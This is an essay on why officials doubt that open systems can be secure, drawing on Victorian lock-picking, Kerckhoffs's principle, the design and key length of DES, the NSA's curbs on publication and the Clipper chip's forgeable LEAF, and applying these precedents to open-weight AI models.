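# Why policymakers find it hard to see how open systems can be secure: precedents from cryptography and software, and their limits for frontier AI

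## What "open" and "secure" mean, and why they seem to conflict

Security by obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a design, and not only of keys or passwords, to keep attackers out. Most cryptographers and computer-security specialists reject it and use the phrase pejoratively. Government officials have often started by assuming that openness weakens security. Since the 1970s they have worried about published ciphers, then about software whose code anyone can read and, most recently, about AI models that anyone can download. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because people use "open" in at least three senses and "secure" in two.

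The officials' starting point is reasonable. A burglar who has the plans of a house knows where the safe is, and a burglar without them has to find out. Hobbs and Dodd (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, reprint a talk in which the London lockmaker Chubb described how gangs robbed banks. They kept a constant watch on the building, bribed the servants and took impressions of the locks. The day before the robbery, they gave two hired men a set of false keys, "a plan of the premises" and a warning about a creaking stair. The plan obviously helped. But the gang had got it by watching and bribing, which the bank's discretion had done nothing to stop, and Chubb added that when a gang found the locks too strong it quietly dropped the job. (He sold locks, so he would say that.)

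Security specialists accept, more than their slogans suggest, that keeping a design secret can help protect a system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) calls this intuition "in a technical sense correct". If a designer builds in every good protection available and then keeps the design secret, an attacker has to work out how the system operates first, which adds a useful delay. But nobody knows how to make those other protections complete, because complex systems have flaws their designers missed. Hiding the system from attackers also hides it from people who would have reported those flaws, and an owner who relies on secrecy may take less care over everything else.

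### Keys and designs

Locks can share a design while each has its own key. An owner who loses a key can change that one lock. But if thieves learn of a weakness in the design, every lock that uses it is vulnerable at once, and the only fix is to replace them all.

A nineteenth-century bank lock shows the difference between a secret design and a secret key. The American firm Day and Newell sold a lock whose key carried movable metal bits. The owner could rearrange the bits, and locking the door with the new arrangement reset the lock to match. In September 1851 a London locksmith named Garbutt took up the firm's challenge to pick it. He saw the lock in pieces, handled the key, and had a smaller lock of the same kind to study. Then Hobbs, who was managing the lock's introduction in England, rearranged the ten bits out of Garbutt's sight and locked it. After thirty days Garbutt returned it unopened.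 He knew the design thoroughly but not the order of the bits. Ten bits have 3,628,800 possible orders, and trying them all at one a minute would take about seven years. A secret key gives little protection if it is too short. Six bits have only 720 possible orders, and another locksmith, who had copied the key of a six-bit lock, found the right one in just under seven hours.

Ciphers work the same way. A simple substitution cipher swaps each letter for another according to a scrambled alphabet, which is the key. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or roughly 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, and correspondents who suspect a leak can switch to a new one without changing the method. Julius Caesar's cipher always moved letters the same number of places. It had no key to change, so anyone who learned the method could read all the messages, past and future. But having many keys does not by itself make a cipher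 secure. Substitution preserves the patterns of the language, so the most common symbol in an English message probably stands for E. Shannon calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that about thirty intercepted letters are enough, in principle, to leave only one plausible reading.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught German in Paris, turned the distinction into a rule for armies. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which bears his name, is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy must be able to capture it without causing trouble. He meant secrecy of the physical apparatus (the tables, codebooks and machines), not of the key. His reasons were practical. The French army of his day used a code dictionary. If many officers carried one, any skirmish could put a copy in enemy hands,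 and an army in the field cannot change its conventions at will. In the Peninsular War, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of Napoleon's general Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

The third requirement is that correspondents can change the key whenever they like. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe's preface to an English translation, notes that readers often forget this requirement, although the second is of little use without it. Kerckhoffs doubted that an army on a long campaign would change keys as often as it should. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) concludes from the two requirements that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

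Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the rule an assumption of his mathematics: "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually. He answered the objection that codebreakers often do not know the system by treating the choice of system as part of the key. An enemy who cannot tell which of three standard types of cipher he is facing has to try all three, which roughly triples his work. In one of those types, the Vigenère cipher, a keyword sets how far each letter is shifted, and adding a single random letter to the keyword multiplies the number of possible keys by 26. Hiding the type of cipher therefore adds some security, but a slightly longer key adds more, and the user can quickly replace a key. A wholly new kind of cipher would puzzle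 the enemy for longer, but Shannon replied that its owner still has to plan for the day the enemy understands it.

Neither rule requires designers to publish their designs or forbids extra secrecy. A designer can keep a cipher's design secret, as long as the cipher would remain secure if an enemy captured it. Hall and colleagues make the same point about modern practice, which does not call for disclosing every detail. In the same article, Kerckhoffs also urged the war ministry to replace its secret methods with one that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries might even copy, but this was policy advice that went beyond his rule. A designer can test in private whether a system is secure even if everyone knows the design, but the claim that it is more secure because everyone knows the design depends on what strangers do when they read it, which only experience can settle.

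### The lock controversy of 1851

Publishing a flaw goes further than publishing a design, and people argued over it before computers existed. Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and announced that every lock made in England was easy to pick. On 22 July, before eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on the door of a Westminster strong-room in 25 minutes. He then opened a padlock that another firm, Bramah, had long displayed in its Piccadilly window, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. This took him 51 hours over sixteen days.

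His method shows why the number of possible keys can be a misleading measure of a lock's security. He put steady pressure on the bolt, felt for the lever binding against it, eased that lever until it came free, and went on to the next. The pressure let him solve the lock one part at a time instead of trying combinations, although the lock's security depended on a thief having to get every part right at once.

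The makers objected, with some justification. Nobody had watched Hobbs pick the padlock. It was about forty years old and had iron parts where newer ones had steel. He had also screwed a fixture to the wooden mounting, and a burglar could not have done that to an iron door unnoticed. The Exhibition's jury doubted that picking a lock under such favourable conditions proved it insecure. Others feared that the publicity would teach dishonest people to pick locks. Hobbs and Dodd answered that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any book could teach them, so silence kept only honest owners uninformed. The French naturalist Réaumur had defended his own account of lock-picking in almost the same terms in the eighteenth century.

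Events partly bore this out. The makers did improve their products. Chubb added notches that defeated the tool Hobbs had used, and Bramah corrected several defects that it found only when it took the padlock apart after losing. But the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the basic method nearly twenty years earlier and the trade had paid little attention, so publication was not enough until the makers were publicly humiliated. Nobody seems to have counted burglaries before and after, and Hobbs had a commercial interest because he was selling a rival lock. The improvements also did nothing for people who already had the old locks on their doors, which is the strongest argument for keeping flaws secret.

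Security researchers now deal with that last difficulty by managing the timing of disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner did not intend) tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. Hobbs, by comparison, gave Chubb one day's notice. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately. Hall and colleagues report wide agreement among specialists that some staged process is better than immediate publication, and that the details should eventually be published.

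The claim that thieves learn of weaknesses first remained a matter of professional experience for a very long time. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer the first game-theoretic model of it. Good and bad hackers each choose a system to examine, and the first to find a flaw in it wins: the good ones report it, the bad ones exploit it. An open system costs nothing to examine and a closed one costs some amount $k$. A hacker's chance of winning depends on his skill relative to everyone else examining the same system. Write $A$ for a system's value times that chance, and $z$ for how strongly the hacker is motivated by the prize. He will prefer the closed system only if

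$$zA_{\text{closed}} - k > zA_{\text{open}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad z > \frac{k}{A_{\text{closed}} - A_{\text{open}}},$$

which requires the closed system to be less crowded, or more valuable, than the open one. Selling or exploiting a flaw usually pays far better than reporting it, so bad hackers are over-represented above the threshold. To put invented figures on it: if getting inside a closed system takes $20,000 of work, a researcher hoping for a $5,000 reward goes elsewhere, and a thief expecting $200,000 does not. Secrecy puts off both, but it puts off the wrong ones more.

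Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by a bad hacker. The condition matters because a closed system that nobody bothers to examine may stay safe, as the officials' intuition suggests. But it is not very demanding. If on average five hackers pick a given target, the chance that none turns up is below 0.7 per cent. The proof also assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free, and that someone will fix a flaw once it is reported. The result is about incentives and does not draw on data from real attacks. It does explain how publishing a design can help each attacker, as the burglar's-plans intuition holds, and still make it less likely that an attacker finds the flaw first.

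### Three things called "open"

A cipher is open when its design is public, while the keys stay with its users. Software is open-source when anyone may read, change and redistribute its human-readable code. Outsiders get the working program as well as a description of it, but a hospital that runs the program still keeps its passwords and patients' records private. An AI model is open-weight when anyone can download, run and alter its weights, the numbers that training produced. The developer releases the finished capability, but reading the weights tells a person very little about how the model works.

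Even within AI, "open" has more than one meaning. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, such as the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The full version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that experts disagree sharply over what "open source AI" means, and that critics accuse some developers of "openwashing", or claiming the label without following the practice.

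Arguments easily shift from one meaning to another. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on using AI to analyse ciphers, takes from Kerckhoffs the lesson that trust in a cipher must never rest on secrecy. It concludes that the AI doing the analysis should itself be open public infrastructure, built on open-weight models. There may be good reasons for that, but they do not follow from Kerckhoffs's rule. He still relied on the secrecy of the key, and his rule concerns what an enemy can do to a cipher's users after capturing the machine, not whether the machine is safe to hand out.

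### Two things called "secure"

In its older sense, "secure" means that a system resists attack. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines security as the mechanisms that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. Suppose a hospital's appointment software has a flaw, and a thief uses it to copy patients' records. The software has done something its owner never intended, and the victims are the people who relied on it. If a stranger reads the code and reports the flaw before the thief finds it, the hospital can install a patch and prevent the theft.

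The newer meaning of "secure" is that nobody can use a system to harm others. Suppose a scammer downloads an open-weight model and has it write thousands of convincing letters to pensioners, each written as if from the recipient's bank. Nobody has attacked the model. It is working as built for someone who lawfully has it, and the victims have never used it. This is misuse, and an outsider who studies the model and reports that it writes persuasive letters has not found a flaw that a patch would obviously fix. Developers instead use safeguards such as training, filters and monitoring to try to stop a model from helping with harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for safeguards inside the model that keep working after others have copied and modified it. It describes the available techniques as early-stage, and adds that users still get around the restrictions on even well-protected closed models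 through prompting.

The two meanings can conflict, and they did so long before AI became a concern. A cipher that nobody can break protects a bank's messages from thieves, but it also protects a kidnapper's messages from the police. It is as secure as a cipher can be in the first sense, yet an official who calls it a threat to security may understand Kerckhoffs correctly. The official is objecting to misuse, which public scrutiny of the cipher cannot address because it can only make the cipher harder to break.

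## The Data Encryption Standard: a published cipher with classified design reasons

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 as a cipher for its unclassified computer data, and banks and other businesses then began using it. The government published every step of the cipher, so only the key was secret, as Kerckhoffs had wanted. But it did not publish the reasons for some of the steps, which an intelligence agency had advised on. Outside cryptographers could study the complete design but could not quite trust it. They suspected, correctly, that the key was too short and, wrongly, that someone had planted a weakness in the cipher's tables.

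### IBM's cipher and the NSA's advice

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set technical standards for the federal government, wanted one cipher that every agency could use. It advertised for designs in May 1973, got few replies, and advertised again in August 1974. IBM submitted a cipher that had begun with a bank's request to protect its cash machines. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty.

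NBS asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help evaluate the design. The NSA both protects the US government's secret communications and deciphers those of foreign governments, so its interests conflicted. A strong public cipher would protect American data, but foreigners could use it too.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering. It found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but that IBM had made all the decisions. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly called the charge that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". But Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine that draws on an internal NSA history, reports that the agency tried to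 get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56.

### What the tables do

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and processes them in sixteen rounds. Each round scrambles one half together with part of the key, then combines the result with the other half.

The scrambling relies on eight small tables called substitution boxes, or S-boxes. For each table, the cipher combines six bits of the message with six bits of the key using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The six-bit result selects one of the table's 64 entries, each four bits long. The cipher then rearranges the 32 bits of output from all eight tables in a fixed order.

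Apart from the tables, DES consists only of XORs and reshuffling. Without the tables, a codebreaker could write the cipher as a set of simple simultaneous equations and solve them for the key. The tables prevent this because their outputs follow no simple formula. A hidden pattern in the tables could therefore let anyone who knew about it break the cipher.

Anyone could read the numbers in the tables, but IBM would not explain why it had chosen them. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and several colleagues worked out some of the design rules by reverse engineering. The numbers were plainly not random, which was consistent with either careful design or a back door. The following year NBS held a workshop on the cipher's mathematics. Participants judged the cipher sound, but some complained that they could not assess it fully without IBM's design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked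 it to keep the criteria secret.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, settled most of this without access to the classified design reasons. In 1988 they began work on an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which they published over the next few years.

A codebreaker who tries to follow one message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Biham and Shamir instead followed the difference between two messages. Suppose the bits $a$ from one message and $b$ from the other reach the same table, and the cipher combines each with the same key bits $k$. Then

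$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The key has cancelled out. The attacker does not know what went into the table, but he knows how the two inputs differed.

Next the attacker needs to guess how the outputs will differ. For any given input difference there are 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give each output difference two pairs. The real tables are less even. In the first one, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs, so a guess of 0010 will be right a quarter of the time, whatever the key is.

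The attacker then chains such predictions from one round to the next. Most pairs of messages will deviate from the predictions in some round. But if a pair comes out of the cipher with the difference he predicted, the predictions for the earlier rounds probably held too, and he can use the pair to work out some of the key bits. The attack requires enough pairs, and the attacker must get the victim's machine to encipher messages he has chosen.

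Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that the IBM team had known about this attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. One rule was that no output difference could arise from more than eight of the 32 pairs, so no single bet was better than one in four. Other rules forced the attacker to win many bets at once. The best pattern left to him needs three neighbouring tables to give no output difference at all in the same round. The odds of that are

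$$\frac{7}{32}\times\frac{4}{32}\times\frac{5}{32}=\frac{35}{8192},$$

or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found ways round the first and last few rounds, but the pattern still has to hold for twelve, and in those it must come off six times. Multiplying 234 by itself six times gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which is also the number of chosen messages that Biham and Shamir estimated they would need. That is more than a thousand terabytes of text. No real attacker could hope to feed that much through a bank's machine.

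According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the tables resisted the attack much better than random tables would have. Coppersmith was defending his own work and admits to strong opinions about it, but readers can check the published tables against the rules he describes. His account cannot prove that the tables hide nothing else, though nobody has since published a back door in them.

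He also explained why IBM had kept its design rules secret. Differential cryptanalysis works against many ciphers, and after talking to the NSA, IBM's team feared that publishing the rules would reveal the technique and make the United States lose an advantage over other countries. This fear was reasonable. In 1988 Bert den Boer used related ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, whose designers had evidently not guarded against them. Secrecy therefore probably helped the NSA read other people's messages for more than a decade. It did not make DES users safer, because the cipher would have resisted the attack just as well if everyone had known about it. It also left them with a suspicion that the people who knew the design rules were not free to dispel.

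Public research also revealed a weakness that IBM's design rules had only partly covered. Shortly before Coppersmith's paper appeared, Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, a second method of attack that needed less text and did not require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith suggested a stricter rule for future ciphers and said that, as far as he could remember, it had not been among the original criteria. He still judged both attacks much harder than trying every key.

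### The 56-bit key

A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Someone who can test keys fast enough can find the right one without knowing anything about S-boxes. Each bit removed from the key halves the work, so going from 64 bits to 56 made the search 256 times easier, and the 48 bits that the NSA wanted would have made it 256 times easier again.

The argument was about how quickly a machine could try every key. At an NBS workshop in August 1976, officials said that their existing computers would need 17,000 years, but a serious attacker would build a computer for the purpose. Most participants thought such a machine would take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and need between six months and ten years for the search. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish the search in a day.

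Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie were more alarmed. In 1977 they published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one key a day. Clayton calculates that this comes to about $50,000 a key if the owner spreads the cost over a year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence declined to settle the question. It reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and it urged NBS to monitor the technology.

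Twenty-one years later, DES was still the standard. US officials said that governments could not read messages encrypted with it, or that each message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months to decrypt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. In July 1998, EFF announced that the machine, which cost less than $250,000, had found the key to a test message in 56 hours.

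The machine was an ordinary personal computer attached to an array of custom chips. It had more than 37,000 search units, according to Rambus, which later bought the firm that designed it. O'Reilly, which published EFF's book about the machine, put the speed of each unit at 2.5 million keys a second. EFF gave the overall speed as more than 88 billion keys a second, which over 56 hours comes to

$$88\times10^{9}\times 56\times 3600 \approx 1.8\times10^{16}$$

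keys, about a quarter of the total. This was slightly lucky, since on average a search has to cover half the keys before it finds the right one. Trying every key would have taken nine and a half days. At the same speed, every possible 48-bit key would have taken 53 minutes, and every 64-bit key more than six and a half years.

Large groups of volunteers had already broken DES by pooling their computers over the internet, most recently in 39 days. A spy could hide a machine like EFF's but, as Diffie pointed out when EFF announced its result, could not use a collaboration of that size on real messages because nobody can hide one. In January 1999, EFF linked its machine to nearly 100,000 PCs and found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999).

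Diffie and Hellman were right, but their $20 million estimate may have been too low for 1977. Trying every key in a day takes about 830 billion tests a second. EFF's machine managed a tenth of that rate for an eightieth of their price, so it did about eight times as much searching per dollar. Computing had become cheaper by far more than that since 1977, so if their estimate had been right, the gain should have been much larger. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because most of EFF's money went on one-time design work, and a second machine would have cost much less. The officials and scientists who doubted them in 1977 were not foolish, but the government was less justified in still using the same argument in 1998.

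Inman has since said that the NSA wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from their competitors, and "against anyone other than a country with a dedicated effort" to break it. A 56-bit key could meet that aim only for a limited time, and by 1998 a small charity could break the cipher.

Publication let outsiders find the flaw before the government adopted the standard, but they had no power to fix it. By the end of 1997, DES was in 747 products, between a third and a half of the market. In a foreword to EFF's book, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would go on using DES for decades because they had spent so much on the equipment.

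### The attempt to restrain publication

Meanwhile, the NSA was worried about a different kind of openness. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on related work. He warned that publishing such research might break arms export laws. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect", he wrote. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found out where he worked. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

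The threat was vague, but the penalties ran up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the rules covered "technical data" very broadly. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, quotes a federal appeals court's remark that even the basic principles of the diesel engine would count, because armies use trucks. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but he advised Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not to present their own papers because the university might find it harder to defend them than a professor. In October they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action, and the next year the Justice Department advised in a nonbinding memo that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional.

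The government used a firmer power, the secrecy order, against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later Davida received the order, under which he could face two years in prison for describing the principles of his invention to anyone outside the federal government. It gave no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders during 1978, after protests and considerable press coverage.

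Inman, who had become director of the NSA in the month of Meyer's letter, thought the agency's concerns were justified and said so publicly. He argued that foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn from published research that their existing ciphers were weak and replace them. The US could then lose important intelligence. Codebreaking had given the US fleet a decisive advantage at Midway in 1942, and in 1972 the NSA had read the Soviet negotiating positions in the talks on limiting nuclear arms.

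In these two arguments, Inman expected public research to produce better ciphers and worried that the wrong people would have them. Neither argument assumes that openness makes a cipher weaker. His third argument, that researchers might publish something that exposed weaknesses in America's own codes, was closer to security by obscurity. By Kerckhoffs's rule, a cipher that publication would make insecure is already inadequate, but the NSA could not simply replace its equipment. Some machines in use around 1980 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

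Hellman answered that circumstances had changed since the war. Businesses were coming to depend on networked computers, he argued, and leaving them without good ciphers was itself a threat to national security. The only early buyers of encryption Inman knew of outside government were drug dealers. He had gone to California to ask why anyone else wanted it, and people there gave him much the same answer.

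Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, modeled on the one for atomic secrets, but had no support in Congress. At his request, the American Council on Education then set up a study group, which proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would suggest any changes or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the recommendations. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would be the first step to a compulsory one.

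Accounts of the NSA's scheme for reviewing papers differ. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the agency had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in only two, and that all sides were satisfied with how these were resolved. Two years later, Pierce declared the scheme a failure, repeating a claim from a 1982 book that researchers had all but ignored it. Wallerstein's count seems the better evidence, since 46 is a respectable number for a field that was producing fewer than a hundred papers a year. But the NSA was still dissatisfied with the scheme because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It had reason to worry. Some years earlier, its reviewers had approved the grant that Ronald Rivest used to develop RSA, the first widely used public-key cipher, because his proposal was too general for them to see what it might lead to.

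The scheme lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He also said that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because for a long time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, and less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. This supports the researchers less than it may seem to, because the harm was small due to slow adoption of their work. But by 2014 Inman agreed with much of Hellman's view. After thieves had stolen parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he could decide again, he would worry less about what the researchers might publish and ask how quickly they could get good encryption into use.

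## The Clipper chip and the export controls on encryption

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that Americans protect their telephone calls with a chip called Clipper. The chip used a secret cipher, Skipjack, which the NSA had designed to be much stronger than DES. Two government agencies would hold the keys to every chip so that police with a court order could listen in. The system was voluntary, but the government also controlled exports of encryption, so it could restrict foreign sales by companies that preferred a different system.

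The Clipper plan began in 1992, when AT&T announced a telephone accessory that would encrypt calls with DES. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative when the government learned of the device. AT&T agreed to switch to the NSA's chip and recalled the DES models, and the government promised to buy a large number of the replacements at over $1,000 each.

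The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) openly stated officials' concern that encryption could frustrate lawful wiretaps at home and, once exported, "thwart foreign intelligence activities". It said Skipjack was kept classified to protect the key-holding system, and did not claim that publishing the cipher would make it weaker.

### The Law Enforcement Access Field

Each chip had its own serial number and secret "unit key". The government split the unit key in half and gave one half to each agency, so that neither could use the key alone. All the chips also shared a "family key".

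Two telephones starting a call agreed on a new 80-bit session key to encrypt the conversation. The sending chip then transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The block contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key.

Police tapping the line would record the call and its LEAF, and use the family key to read the serial number. They would take that number and their court order to the two agencies, combine the two halves of the unit key, and use it to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

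A criminal would prefer not to send the LEAF, so the designers made the receiving chip decrypt messages only after it received a LEAF that passed a check. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it could not verify that the first 112 bits were genuine. It could only test whether the checksum matched the session key and the rest of the block.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, worked out what this meant after the NSA gave him a prototype of a related device, a plug-in card for computers. As Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, explains, the card rejected a LEAF left over from an earlier session, and it rejected a genuine one with a single bit changed. However, a 16-bit checksum has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a completely random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. The sender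 can try random strings on his own card until one works. Each attempt took Blaze about 38 milliseconds, so on average the search would last

$$65{,}536 \times 0.038\ \text{seconds} \approx 2{,}490\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds.

The recipient's chip would accept the forged LEAF and decrypt the message normally, without the recipient having to cooperate or know about the forgery. But police who opened the LEAF would find a random serial number and a meaningless string where the session key should have been. The sender could therefore use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access, which the system was meant to prevent. Two cooperating criminals did not need to search for a forgery. The sender could leave out the LEAF, and the recipient's card could generate one and feed it back to itself.

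NIST (1994), the standards agency formerly called NBS, replied that the government had met its "basic design objective". The reply had some merit, because callers would not wait 42 minutes for a telephone call to connect, and Blaze agreed that calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. His attack was practical mainly for email, faxes and stored files. He had also tested a prototype, and the NSA intended to make later versions harder to bypass.

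Each repair had a drawback, though. Making the card take two seconds to check each LEAF would have made forgery about fifty times slower, but it would also have delayed every honest user. If the card shut down after too many bad LEAFs, a vandal could have disabled it by adding noise to the line. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search to about five years on one card, but the LEAF's other two parts already filled the 112 bits not used by the existing checksum. The designers would have had to either enlarge the LEAF, which meant re-engineering much of the system, or remove bits from the encrypted session key, which the police would then have had to guess.

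Blaze doubted that any version could be both useful and secure against every attempt to get around it. In an ordinary encrypted call, both parties want the protection to work, but Clipper was protecting the interests of a wiretapper who took no part in the call, against callers who owned the equipment and might both want to shut him out.

### What reviewers found in Skipjack

The White House had promised to let respected outsiders examine the secret cipher, Skipjack. Five accepted and agreed not to reveal how it worked. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break it faster than by trying every key. Its 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so trying every key would take 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as long. They calculated that if the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, it would take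 24 halvings, or 36 years, for a search of Skipjack's keys to cost as little as a search of DES's keys did in 1993.

The panel also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, having assumed throughout that the attacker knew the algorithm. It gave two other reasons for classifying the cipher. Publication might reveal techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information, and it would let manufacturers build devices that worked with Clipper telephones but left out a proper LEAF.

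Skipjack satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, but the police's access depended on keeping the design secret. The government used that secrecy, and the tamper-resistant chips that concealed the design, to control users rather than protect them.

The review panel met for three days in June and three in July, did some work in between, and said it did not have time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale. It mostly reviewed how the agency had tested the cipher, Skipjack. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The panel's own tests found nothing wrong, but readers had to trust its account of evidence they could not see. The panel judged only the cipher and put off judging the rest, because parts of the key-holding system were still being designed.

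The government published Skipjack in June 1998. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes the attack that came closest to breaking it. Biham and Shamir had attacked DES with differential cryptanalysis, which tracks likely differences between messages. The Skipjack attack instead used a difference that could never occur.

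Skipjack splits its 64-bit input into four words. The analysts showed that if two messages differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, then after round 16 they must have different third words and identical fourth words. Working backwards, they showed that if the messages differ only in the first word after round 28, then after round 16 they must have identical third words and different fourth words. These results contradict each other, so the same two messages cannot meet both conditions. An attacker can therefore guess the key bits used in the outer rounds and discard any guess that implies this impossible result, until, with enough messages, only the right key remains.

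This attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions against a version of Skipjack with 31 of its 32 rounds, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key. Against the full cipher, it is slower than trying every key. But the security margin was thin. When the analysts removed three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a personal computer could break the altered cipher in seconds. The NSA may have known exactly how small a margin was safe, or it may have been somewhat lucky.

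Public analysis also contained mistakes. Another team announced attacks on up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan showed that several of them did not work. He could check them because both the cipher and the claims about it were public.

Skipjack became obsolete as computers got faster. When NIST proposed to stop approving it, Schneier (2016) wrote in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines* that he saw nothing sinister in the decision, because an 80-bit key and 64-bit blocks had become too small.

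The secret cipher held up and the partly public protocol around it did not, so this is poor evidence that secret designs are always weak. An agency with dozens of expert codebreakers could test a cipher adequately in private, and Skipjack drew on decades of earlier work. Outside scrutiny helped most with the escrow protocol, which was new and hurried and had a harder job to do. On 27 January 1994, nearly two weeks before the government issued NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Ken Shirriff suggested on an internet newsgroup that the checksum might be too short.

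Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Blaze thought so, because a central store of everyone's keys would attract thieves and because the chips were expensive when software could encrypt almost for free. Only AT&T brought out a full product based on the system. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) cancelled the standard, and the only organisation that commented was in favour of the withdrawal.

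### Encryption as a munition

US export law treated encryption as a weapon. Americans could use any cipher at home, but a company needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad. Putting free encryption software on the internet could count as exporting it.

From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10¹² possible values, all of which EFF's 1998 machine could have tried in about twelve seconds. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in about eight days without special hardware, using idle computers. Netscape offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys, but many other companies did not want to maintain two products.

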